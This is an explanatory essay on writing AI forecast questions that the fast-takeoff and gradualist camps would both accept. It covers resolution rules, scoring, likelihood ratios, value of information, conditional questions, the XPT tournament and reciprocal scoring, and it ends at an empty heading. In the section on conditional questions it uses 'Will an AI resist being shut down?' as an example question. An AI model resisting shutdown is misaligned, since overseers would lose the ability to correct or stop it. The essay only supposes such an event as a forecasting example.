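# Writing AI forecast questions that opposing camps will both accept as settled

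## The two camps and how a forecast question is settled

A forecast question is a question about the future with rules for deciding the answer. Forecasters reply with a probability, such as 30%, and after the deadline somebody decides what happened, a decision called the question's resolution. Metaculus and similar websites host thousands of these questions on elections, wars, epidemics and artificial intelligence (AI).

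People hope the answers to forecast questions about AI will also show who is right in a larger argument between two camps. The fast-takeoff camp expects AI progress to accelerate sharply once AI automates AI research, with extreme effects within years. ("Takeoff" is the field's word for the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it.) The gradualist camp expects AI's effects to spread over decades, because adoption, institutions and real-world trial and error slow them down. The camps also disagree about which events would count as evidence, so a question helps only if both accept its wording before they know the answer.

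### What each camp expects

The best-known statement of the fast-takeoff view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and two colleagues published in April 2025. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that is good at writing code and uses it to speed up AI research, which produces better AI and speeds up the research further. By early 2026, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI help. In March 2027, AI takes over coding completely, and algorithms improve at four times the human pace. By the end of that year, AI beats the best humans at every cognitive task. Robots and factories multiply only from 2028, as Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

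The arithmetic behind the last stretch comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). For each step, they guessed how long human researchers would need on their own, and then how much AI would speed them up. Their median guess is that humans alone would need 19 years to get from an AI that matches the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better. With AI doing the research at 25 to 250 times the human pace, that step would take about four months. Their median for the whole path from a superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year, but they are very uncertain. If the coder arrives in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100.

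The same month, the Knight First Amendment Institute published the gradualists' best-known text, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University. They count even technologies as important as electricity and the internet as "normal". Their causal chain starts with an invention, such as a new kind of language model. Companies then have to turn it into products, people have to choose to use them, and firms and governments have to adapt their procedures, laws and habits. Each stage has its own speed limit. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary that Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed in draft, adds that later stages also affect earlier ones, since developers can often improve a technology only by watching people use it. The program AlphaZero became unbeatable at chess within hours by playing itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because each round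 of improvement had to wait for careful trials on real roads.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that even a very clever AI could not get around all this, because the main bottlenecks lie outside the AI system and an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption, and that the most cautious ones matter much less. The group counts AI companies among the aggressive users, since little regulation stands in their way, and argues that once they had superintelligence they could use it to cut through other people's red tape. Human teenagers learn to drive in months, so the group takes self-driving cars' two decades on the road as a sign that today's AI learns inefficiently from data, which better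 AI might fix.

Many people hold views outside the two camps. Lifland himself told AXRP that his median time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, but that he saw roughly a one in five chance of it taking more than ten. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can simply take a middle position, because the two worldviews rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They also object to being called sceptics, and say their expectations about AI and jobs are at the more aggressive end of the range among economists. The two author groups have since written a joint essay.

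The camps can agree on when AI will be able to do scientific research and still disagree about how fast technology will advance afterwards. Ajeya Cotra gives an example in *Not all short timelines are created equal*. Suppose everyone agrees that in 2028 AI will be able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields like batteries, materials and robotics. The question is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields will then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself to unfathomable levels within months and then delivers centuries of technology in months or less. On what this debate calls the "slow" view, AI must first automate the physical production of chips and machines, and the world becomes unrecognisable over several years. Many sceptics expect research to speed up modestly or keep its present pace.

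Cotra notes that people who expect slower change usually expect it to start later as well, but the two beliefs can be held separately. OpenAI's strategy assumes that an early start with a slow, continuous takeoff is the safest path, according to *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*. The 2027 in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' most likely year, and their medians were later. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Reaching 2028 without superintelligence would therefore not refute the fast-takeoff camp, nor would automating coding that year refute the gradualists.

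### The parts of a question

To settle an invented question such as "Will the US economy grow by more than 5% in 2029?", a judge would need much more than that sentence.

| Part | What the full question would contain |
|---|---|
| Event | Real US GDP (output adjusted for inflation) is more than 5% higher in 2029 than in 2028 |
| Deadline | 31 December 2029 |
| Resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide the answer) | Compare the two annual totals, not the two fourth quarters. Use the first published estimate and ignore revisions. Exactly 5.0% counts as "no" |
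| Resolution source | The Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that publishes the GDP figures |
| Judge | A named member of the platform's staff |
| Rule for annulment | If the bureau publishes no annual figure by 30 June 2030, the judge closes the question without an answer |

Whether both camps accept a question as settled depends mostly on its procedural details. Statisticians revise GDP figures for years afterwards, so without a rule on revisions the same year could count as a "yes" in January and a "no" in September. The question also needs a rule for annulment. If the source disappears and nobody has planned for it, the judge has to improvise, which gives the losing side a reason to object. Some platforms label an annulled question "ambiguous" or "N/A".

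Predictions in essays usually lack several of these parts. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events. To settle this, a judge would need to know how large a lead is meaningful, which humans count as trained, which events to include, and the deadline. The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone is also hard to judge. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. No company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would be ruling on a hypothetical.

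### How forecasters get their scores

The usual way to score a forecast is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

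Suppose a fast-takeoff forecaster gives the GDP question 40% and a gradualist gives it 5%. If growth stays at or below 5%, they score 0.16 and 0.0025. If growth passes 5%, they score 0.36 and about 0.90. The gradualist scores much worse in that case because they were nearly certain it wouldn't happen.

The score squares the error so that a forecaster does best by reporting the probability she believes. Suppose she believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. Her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so exaggerating in either direction makes her expected score worse.

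However, one score is weak evidence of who has the better worldview. An event with a true probability of 40% fails to happen six times in ten, and the forecaster who said 40% made no mistake. Averages over many questions are much stronger evidence, provided the questions don't all depend on the same underlying event. Forecasts as wide as the one in *Takeoff Forecast* are even harder to test, because superintelligence in 2060 would fall well inside the interval. If a question is annulled, it produces no score.

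### Questions aimed at a disagreement

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger disagreement. The same question can be a crux for one side but not the other. For example, Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* authors, treats self-improving AI as a crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed it. They explained in their guide that they don't think it would lead to superintelligence, so it isn't a crux for them. But in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they acknowledge that they could be wrong about self-improvement, that it might bring some sudden effects, and that early warning systems for it are important.

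The same mismatch occurs in the other direction. Narayanan and Kapoor care most about how AI spreads through the whole economy, while the AI Futures Project rests most of its case on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. A gradualist would count slow uptake in hospitals or factories as supporting evidence, but it would do little to change Kokotajlo's mind.

With a conditional question, forecasters give the probability of one event assuming another occurs. An example is "If some company has a superhuman coder before 2030, will superintelligence follow within two years?" This format helps separate how fast AI progresses from when it reaches a given milestone, so two people who disagree widely about the first milestone can still compare their answers about the second. But if the condition never comes true, the judge has to annul the question.

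The condition also needs wording that a judge can check. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been clear whether it was forecasting real dates or dates for a world in which AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. It chose the second. That is more precise, but it opens a new argument. If the milestones come late, the forecasters can blame regulation and their critics can blame the technology, and somebody would have to decide how much of the delay each one caused. (On the group's own reckoning, events have so far moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.)

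An adversarial collaboration is a study that opponents design or carry out together under agreed rules. The term comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wanted a more productive alternative to academics attacking each other in print. In forecasting, the opponents might write the questions together, so that neither can later complain about the wording.

### A question that both camps could win

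Now consider "Will AI transform the economy by 2030?" It has a deadline and, loosely speaking, an event. It has nothing else.

Suppose that in 2030 almost every office uses AI tools, growth is 2.5%, and a judge has to decide whether AI has transformed the economy. Both camps can keep their views whichever way the judge rules. If the ruling is "yes", the fast-takeoff camp can say that it happened quickly, as they warned, and the gradualists can say that electricity transformed the economy too, and this is what a normal technology looks like. If the ruling is "no", the gradualists can say that they always expected it to take decades, and the fast-takeoff camp can say that the explosion starts inside the AI companies and reaches the wider economy last.

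This has already happened on a small scale. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a study finding that 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. They took the low hours as a sign that adoption may be slower than it looks. The AI Futures Project answered that hours are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. It preferred to look at how much people were willing to pay, and at a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Both sides accepted the figures but had never agreed beforehand on which ones would count.

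Asking instead whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive by 2030 doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that definitions of AGI rest on a system's effects on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in tests. The effects become visible only after the long process of adoption, and nobody knows how to measure the inner workings. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen was ready to call it AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement.

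Forecast questions based on tests are easy to judge. Metaculus, for example, has a question on "human-machine intelligence parity" that uses exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor object that developers can build systems that pass such tests but aren't useful in the real world. They could therefore accept that the question had resolved "yes" and still see no reason to change their views on the economy.

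## What makes a question informative to both sides

A question can have perfect resolution criteria and still change neither camp's views, as may be true of the exam questions on Metaculus. Its answer can distinguish between two worldviews only if the camps assign it different probabilities or draw different conclusions from it. Forecasters can write down each camp's numbers before anyone knows the answer and use them to estimate how useful the question is.

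### The likelihood ratio

Suppose the fast-takeoff view implies a 50% chance of some event by 2028, and the gradualist view implies 20%. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the actual outcome was on each view. If the event happens, the ratio is 50/20, or 2.5 to 1 in favour of the fast-takeoff view. If it doesn't, the ratio is 80/50, or 1.6 to 1 in favour of the gradualist view.

By Bayes' theorem, a reader's new odds are her old odds multiplied by this ratio. If she thinks one of the two views is right but has no idea which, a "yes" raises her confidence in the fast-takeoff view from 50% to 71%, and a "no" lowers it to 38%.

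If both camps give an outcome the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the outcome gives an observer no reason to move towards either camp. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses the example of whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which has no bearing on theories of AI. A question about AI can be just as uninformative. If both camps are 90% sure that AI will pass a certain coding test next year, the result can't favour either.

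The event also needs a fair chance of happening. Karger and colleagues note that a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of nuclear extinction, but they put its probability below 0.001%. A question about it will almost certainly resolve "no", and neither side will learn anything from it. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people would be much weaker evidence, but their probability might be 1–10%.

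### Value of information

The likelihood ratio suits an onlooker choosing between two worldviews. People in the camps already have an opinion on some larger question and want to know how much the answer to a smaller one would change that opinion.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, has a formula for this called the value of information (VOI). Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, call the larger question U, for "ultimate". Call the smaller one Q, and write P(U|Q) for the probability of U if Q happens. The formula uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *r* is from an old one *p*:

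KL(*r*, *p*) = *r* log(*r*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) log((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*))

This has a concrete meaning. The log score is an alternative to the Brier score: it is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If *r* is the right probability, the KL divergence is how much her log score will improve, on average, when she switches from *p* to *r*. The value of information is the average improvement over both possible answers to Q:

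VOI = P(Q) × KL(P(U|Q), P(U)) + P(not Q) × KL(P(U|not Q), P(U))

An event that would change her mind completely, but that she thinks is nearly impossible, therefore gets a low value.

The researchers chose logarithms because many of their forecasters gave tiny probabilities, and they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But a forecaster who is nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so her VOI will be low for every question. The researchers therefore also divide her VOI by its maximum, the value of learning the answer to U itself. The resulting "percent of maximum" is the share of her uncertainty about U that she expects Q to remove (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*).

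### A worked example

Let U be "AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100", meaning roughly human extinction or a permanent collapse. Let Q be an event that might happen by 2030. The numbers below are invented, but the starting points are close to those of the two groups in the institute's 2023 study.

| | Camp A | Camp B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of Q | 50% | 20% | |
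| Probability of catastrophe now | 20% | 0.2% | 19.8 |
| If Q happens | 30% | 0.6% | 29.4 |
| If Q doesn't happen | 10% | 0.1% | 9.9 |

A camp's numbers are coherent if its current probability equals the average of the two probabilities it might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Both camps' numbers are coherent. Camp A's current 20% equals 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, and Camp B's current 0.2% equals 0.2 × 0.6% + 0.8 × 0.1%.

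Forecasters can easily fail this test by accident. If Camp B gave Q a 50% chance and left its other numbers unchanged, the "yes" branch alone would contribute 0.3%, more than the total of 0.2%. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts for this error and asked people to revise the faulty ones. They dropped six sets that never became coherent. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to keep such answers, because someone who starts at 10% and gives conditional answers that imply 13% has already learned something by thinking about Q.

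With base-10 logarithms, which the institute uses, the VOI of Q is 0.0141 for Camp A and 0.00033 for Camp B. Camp A's figure is about 42 times as large, mostly because Camp A starts out much less certain. As a percentage of each camp's maximum, the figures are 6.5% and 5.3%, so Q is about equally informative to both.

The camps would disagree about how much Camp B is going to learn. Camp A puts Q at 50%, much higher than Camp B does, and using that figure in Camp B's formula nearly doubles Camp B's VOI. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that when such a mismatch is large, one side can bet that the other will be more surprised than it expects.

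### Value of discrimination

An answer that informs both camps might still push them further apart. The value of discrimination (VOD) is the camps' current disagreement minus their expected disagreement after Q resolves. The institute calls Q a convergent crux if its VOD is positive and a divergent crux if it is negative.

The gap is now 19.8 percentage points. It widens to 29.4 if Q happens and narrows to 9.9 if it doesn't. The camps also disagree about how likely Q is, so to average these two outcomes we use 35%, halfway between their forecasts. The expected gap is then 0.35 × 29.4 + 0.65 × 9.9, or about 16.7 points. Q should close about three points of the gap on average, but only because it probably won't happen.

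The institute's formula differs from this in two ways. First, it measures disagreement by adding two KL divergences. If the camps' probabilities are *a* and *b*, the disagreement is

D(*a*, *b*) = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

The first term is what Camp B would gain by switching to Camp A's view if Camp A is right, and the second is the same gain with the camps swapped. Their sum equals (*a* − *b*) times the difference between the camps' log odds, so it depends on both the gap in percentage points and the ratio of the camps' odds.

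Second, the institute combines the two forecasts of Q by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Camp A's odds are 1 and Camp B's are 0.25, so the mean is 0.5, which is a probability *w* of one third. The full formula is

VOD = D(now) − *w* × D(if Q) − (1 − *w*) × D(if not Q)

In the example, the disagreement is 0.415 now, 0.544 if Q happens and 0.202 if it doesn't. The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.316, so the VOD is about 0.099, or 24% of the present disagreement. When the gap is measured in percentage points, the reduction is only 16%. Most of the difference between the two measures arises when Q happens. Camp B then triples its probability while Camp A raises its own by half, so the camps end up 50-fold apart instead of 100-fold, even though the gap in percentage points has grown.

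I think both measures are worth reporting, since a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge what effect a "yes" would have.

### Why neither camp can expect to move in a known direction

A coherent forecaster's expected future probability is the same as her present one. If she knew that the evidence would raise it, she should raise it today. The possible changes can still differ in size, as long as they average to zero. Camp B's probability has a 20% chance of rising by 0.4 and an 80% chance of falling by 0.1, so the expected rise and the expected fall are both 0.08.

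One participant in the institute's study noticed this problem in his own forecast. He had put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100 million. On a call, he estimated that there was a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change his mind, and that the change would almost certainly be upwards. It then occurred to him that his forecast might be too low, and he multiplied it by ten. (He later did so again, with "very little in the way of logic", as he admitted.)

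The same rule limits how open-minded a very confident forecaster can claim to be. McCaslin and colleagues note that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million can give at most a one in a thousand chance that their estimate will ever reach 0.1%.

Neither camp expects its own probability to change on average, so each can expect the gap between them to narrow only if it expects the other to move. Camp A gives Q a 50% chance, so it expects Camp B's future forecast to average 0.35% and the gap to average 19.65 points, hardly less than today. Camp B gives Q a 20% chance, so it expects Camp A's future forecast to average 14% and the gap to average 13.8 points.

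Suppose the camps agreed that Q had a 50% chance. Camp B might then move to 0.3% after a "yes" or 0.1% after a "no", which is still coherent. The gap between the camps would be 29.7 points after a "yes" and 9.9 after a "no", an average of 19.8, so Q would inform both camps but leave the gap in points unchanged on average. (On the institute's measure, the disagreement would grow by about 1.5%.) For a question to bring the camps together on average, they usually have to make different forecasts on it. If they agree about how likely a "yes" is and disagree only about what it would mean, both can learn from the answer without moving closer on average.

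Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a nearly perfect convergent crux. Alice puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused transformative economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Their disagreement is almost entirely about the chance of that growth, which Alice puts at 1% and Bob at 44%. Once they learn whether it happened, over 99% of their disagreement should disappear. But fast-takeoff forecasters and gradualists rarely disagree this neatly, because they also disagree about what a given outcome would imply.

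All of this assumes that people will update as they said they would. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe two classic excuses for a failed forecast: the event almost happened, or it will happen eventually. People who argue about the pace of AI can always use the second. The paper's remedy is for rival camps to make "reputational bets", in which they agree before seeing the data how far they will adjust their confidence. For example, before a forecasting tournament, defenders and critics of the idea of general intelligence could have agreed what to conclude from whether scores on a pattern-recognition test predicted forecasters' accuracy. Nobody can force the losers to honour such an agreement, but it makes the excuses more embarrassing.

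### The limits of conditional questions

Both of the institute's formulas need answers to conditional questions, which have several weaknesses.

The most basic problem with conditional questions is that only one branch happens, so forecasts for the other can't be scored. Even if Q happens, Camp B's forecast of 0.6% can't be scored until the catastrophe question resolves, which could take until 2100. Rare conditions make this worse. Someone who answers 20 conditional questions, each with a condition that has a 5% chance of happening, can expect about one condition to come true, so she has little opportunity to learn from her mistakes.

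Rosenberg and colleagues concede that there is little evidence on whether people are good at forecasts like these, and one result gives some reason for doubt. On a question about AI causing increasingly deadly accidents, the more worried group's typical answer changed from alarm to mild reassurance when people spent an hour on it rather than ten minutes.

Conditional forecasts also show correlation, not causation. A forecaster who says that catastrophe is more likely if the US government passes strict AI rules by 2030 may well think that the rules would help, but that the government would pass them only if AI had become frightening. Karger and colleagues make the same point about a steep carbon tax, which could look useless if politicians adopted it only after Florida was under water. They suggest asking what a policy would do if it came into force immediately. This removes the confusion,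 but nobody can settle the answer, because the policy won't come into force immediately.

Correlation is usually enough for two camps trying to learn from events. A smoke alarm is useful even though it doesn't cause fires. But the camps may read the question differently. One may ask what else must be true in a world where Q happens, while the other imagines today's world with Q added and nothing else changed. The institute's wording allowed both readings, and the researchers could only infer from people's explanations that most had chosen the first. A question writer should specify which reading she wants.

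The camps may picture different events when they read the same question. The institute's example is "Will an AI resist being shut down?" Someone who thinks AI is dangerous will imagine a range of cases that includes an AI fighting off powerful governments, while someone who doesn't will expect an event that only technically meets the resolution criteria. If the first person raises her forecast a lot and the second barely changes his, they will seem to disagree about what the event would mean, even though they might react identically to the same actual event. More precise wording helps, though the researchers doubt it can remove the problem completely.

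A related difficulty, according to Molly, is that people group events differently. One person may think in terms of "institutional competence" and so see questions about government responses to two crises as practically the same question. Another may treat the two crises separately and need both answers. Molly suggests asking each person to make forecasts on the other's questions, so that neither has to accept a framework the other chose.

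### Rigor against relevance

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the research behind *Forecasting Tournaments*, thinks there is a trade-off between rigor and relevance. A rigorous question has a deadline and an answer that nobody can reasonably dispute. A relevant one concerns something people care about, such as whether China is becoming more aggressive. In a talk for *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock said that rigorous questions tend to be about small things. A single naval clash in the South China Sea is easy to verify, but it is weak evidence of what China intends.

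His remedy is to ask a cluster of small questions that each give a little evidence about the large one. For China, he suggested questions on topics such as clashes over disputed islands, fishing rights, drone sales and defence spending. Karger and colleagues later added that the indicators in a cluster should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other.

The second condition is important because independent questions that are weak on their own can together provide quite strong evidence. Suppose there are ten events like the earlier one, each with a 50% chance on the fast-takeoff view and 20% on the gradualist view. Suppose also that, once you assume either view, the outcome of one event doesn't change the probabilities of the others. If the fast-takeoff view is right, about five should happen, and the combined likelihood ratio would then be about 9 to 1 in its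 favour. If the gradualists are right, about two should happen, giving a ratio of about 7 to 1 for them.

But if all ten questions depend on whether one company releases one model, their combined ratio can be at most 2.5 to 1, the same as for a single question. If the camps give each event the same probability, every ratio is 1, and multiplying a thousand of them still gives 1. This could well happen with AI, since people who disagree enormously about the end of the century often make similar forecasts for the next few years.

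The political scientist Margaret Levi raised another objection during Tetlock's talk. Several hostile acts might each be a brief decision with its own local cause, and might not add up to a more aggressive country. Tetlock agreed, but said the acts would still shift the probabilities in one direction. I think he is right only if both camps have said in advance how much each act would shift them. Otherwise they can argue about the acts just as they would have argued about the large question.

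Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried the method on a dispute over how the relationship between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would develop over five years. Its researchers interviewed and surveyed 17 experts and policymakers, then split them into those who expected the relationship to improve and those who didn't. They broke the question into measurable parts and collected forecasts on them from the 17 and from a crowd of nearly 400 forecasters.

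The two groups' forecasts differed clearly on how many Americans had low confidence in the military, how much revenue the big technology companies would earn, and how much their defence contracts would be worth. On all three, the crowd sided with the less optimistic group. The groups mostly agreed about how each factor would affect the relationship, except that nearly half of the optimists thought a stronger US technology sector would improve it, and none of the others did. Even a perfect forecast of the sector's strength couldn't settle that disagreement, because the groups would draw different conclusions from it.

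The method was useful for locating the disagreement, but the sample was tiny. The crowd's opinion also isn't an outcome, and an expert who trusts his own judgement could ignore it. CSET hoped such exercises would reduce disagreement, but presented this one only as a proof of concept.

Another way to gain relevance is to let people settle the large question by judgement. Tetlock mentioned asking forecasters to predict whether a panel of experts would later conclude that Russia had become more aggressive. Karger and colleagues propose "reciprocal scoring", in which teams of accurate forecasters try to predict each other's median answer. Teams can get their scores within days, even on questions about the distant future. However, the score measures agreement between forecasters, who may all share the same mistake. A camp that distrusts the panel or the forecasters has little reason to accept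 the result.

Tetlock's most ambitious proposal lets the opposing camps choose the small questions. Each camp would write ten or twenty questions that it expects to answer better than its opponents, and both would forecast all of them. A camp wins outright if it does better on both lists. The losers could still refuse to change their minds, but they would have chosen half of the questions. Tetlock noted that famous experts have little reason to enter, because their admirers already expect them to win and the best they can realistically do is keep the reputation they have.

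## Tournaments and expert panels with opposing forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Tetlock had doubted that famous experts would enter a contest against their opponents, but 89 experts on AI and other threats to humanity agreed to forecast alongside 80 superforecasters, generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The AI experts expected faster progress and much more danger than the superforecasters did, though the two groups weren't the fast-takeoff and gradualist camps. The tournament therefore tested whether people who disagree in this way can reduce their disagreement by forecasting together.

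### Four months of debate

The XPT had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then worked in teams, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's arguments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share anything the others had missed.

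The median forecasts on AI were far apart:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The Forecasting Research Institute made the opinion of Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, the test of whether AGI had arrived. This makes clear who decides. But Bostrom is famous for taking superintelligence seriously, so a gradualist who disliked his ruling would have an easy excuse to ignore it. Only five AI experts answered this question, so their figures are also shaky.

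Debate hardly moved anyone. In *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the institute reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although it had offered money for persuading others. At the end, the AI experts still thought extinction from AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. (The institute later ran a smaller study, with 22 people, to look for the cruxes behind this disagreement.)

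### How the AI questions came out

During the tournament, participants could rely only on each other's arguments, but by mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group had assigned to the outcome of each of four AI questions. The last column below adds the likelihood ratio.

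| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 mathematics olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

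AI did better than either group expected, and the experts were less surprised. The four outcomes aren't independent, since the same few years of progress in language models produced all of them. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, while treating the outcomes as a single piece of evidence gives about 3 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, probably closer to 3 to 1.

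Across all 38 questions, the experts had no such lead. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. On climate technology, the experts did worse. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air, the experts by more. So the AI experts may have understood AI better, or experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own field and have happened to be right about AI, and four questions are too few to tell which.

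Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

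The institute had also hoped to learn whose views on the distant future deserve more trust. It divided participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. Accuracy had almost no correlation with any of these estimates, and accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as inaccurate ones.

The AI questions therefore distinguished the groups by their forecasts of benchmark progress but did not settle their disagreement about risk. A superforecaster can admit that she underestimated MATH scores, expect higher scores next time, and still put the probability of extinction at 0.38%. To hold her to a change in that estimate, someone would have needed to ask her in 2022 how much a high score should raise it.

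Several questions that resolve in 2030 are closer to what the camps argue about, including ones on labour force participation in rich countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services. On the Bostrom question, the likelihood ratio will be 9 to 1 in the experts' favour if he affirms by 2030 that AGI exists. If he doesn't, it will be about 1.1 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour, which is almost no evidence.

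### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasters can wait until 2030 for a score, but not until 2100. Reciprocal scoring is an attempt to get around this. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, recommend the following procedure:

1. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records and splits them into two independent groups.
2. Everyone answers the same question, such as how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.
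3. The organiser finds each group's median answer.
4. Each forecaster gets a prize that depends on how close her answer is to the other group's median. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance.

A forecaster who expects the other group to be skilled and honest will expect its median to be close to the truth, so her best strategy is to work out the truth herself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people pick when they have to match each other without communicating.

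However, forecasters can also coordinate on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of pandemic deaths. They could do no work and say zero, do a quick search and say 100 million, or build a serious model and say 500 million. If each expects the others to say zero, none of them can gain by switching to 500 million alone. The same is true of the other two answers, so the prize by itself rewards agreement on any of them.

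The paper's solution is to assume that Anna always does the hard work and that Bob and Charlie know it. They can then win only by matching her, which requires doing the work too. The solution also assumes that everyone who works hard will reach the same answer.

That assumption fails when the forecasters belong to opposing camps. Suppose an AI expert believes that the risk of extinction is 3%, but her prize depends on matching the superforecasters. If she expects their median to be 0.38%, she should write that instead. She may get an excellent score, but her answer shows only that she knows what superforecasters think. If the organiser scores each camp against the other, both have a reason to report their opponents' view instead of their own.

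Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster who thinks the others are biased will adjust her answer to match that bias. They suggest recruiting people with such good records that nobody would expect them to be biased. But a record of forecasting elections and wars may not persuade an AI expert that superforecasters are right about AI, and the XPT's benchmark questions have since given her reason to doubt them.

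Private information causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language should ignore it if she thinks the other group won't find it. The paper's remedy is to use large teams that share what they know. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This wouldn't help with an employee of an AI company who has used an unreleased model, because outsiders have practically no chance of discovering what she knows. (The paper also discusses laziness and cheating by friends on opposite teams, which organisers can limit with monitoring and anonymity.)

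Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices, all with answers due by the end of the month. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. In the first, the most accurate people by Brier score won $100. In the second, the money went to those whose answers came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. The third was a control group, with winners chosen by lottery.

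The reciprocal-scoring group did about as well as the Brier-scoring group on central estimates, and both beat the control group. When the researchers also counted the ranges people gave around those estimates, the Brier group did slightly better, by a statistically significant margin. So reciprocal scoring can motivate useful effort on short-term questions with plenty of public data. But questions about next week's oil prices don't divide people into camps, so the test couldn't show how the method performs on questions that do.

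### A panel that judges its own question

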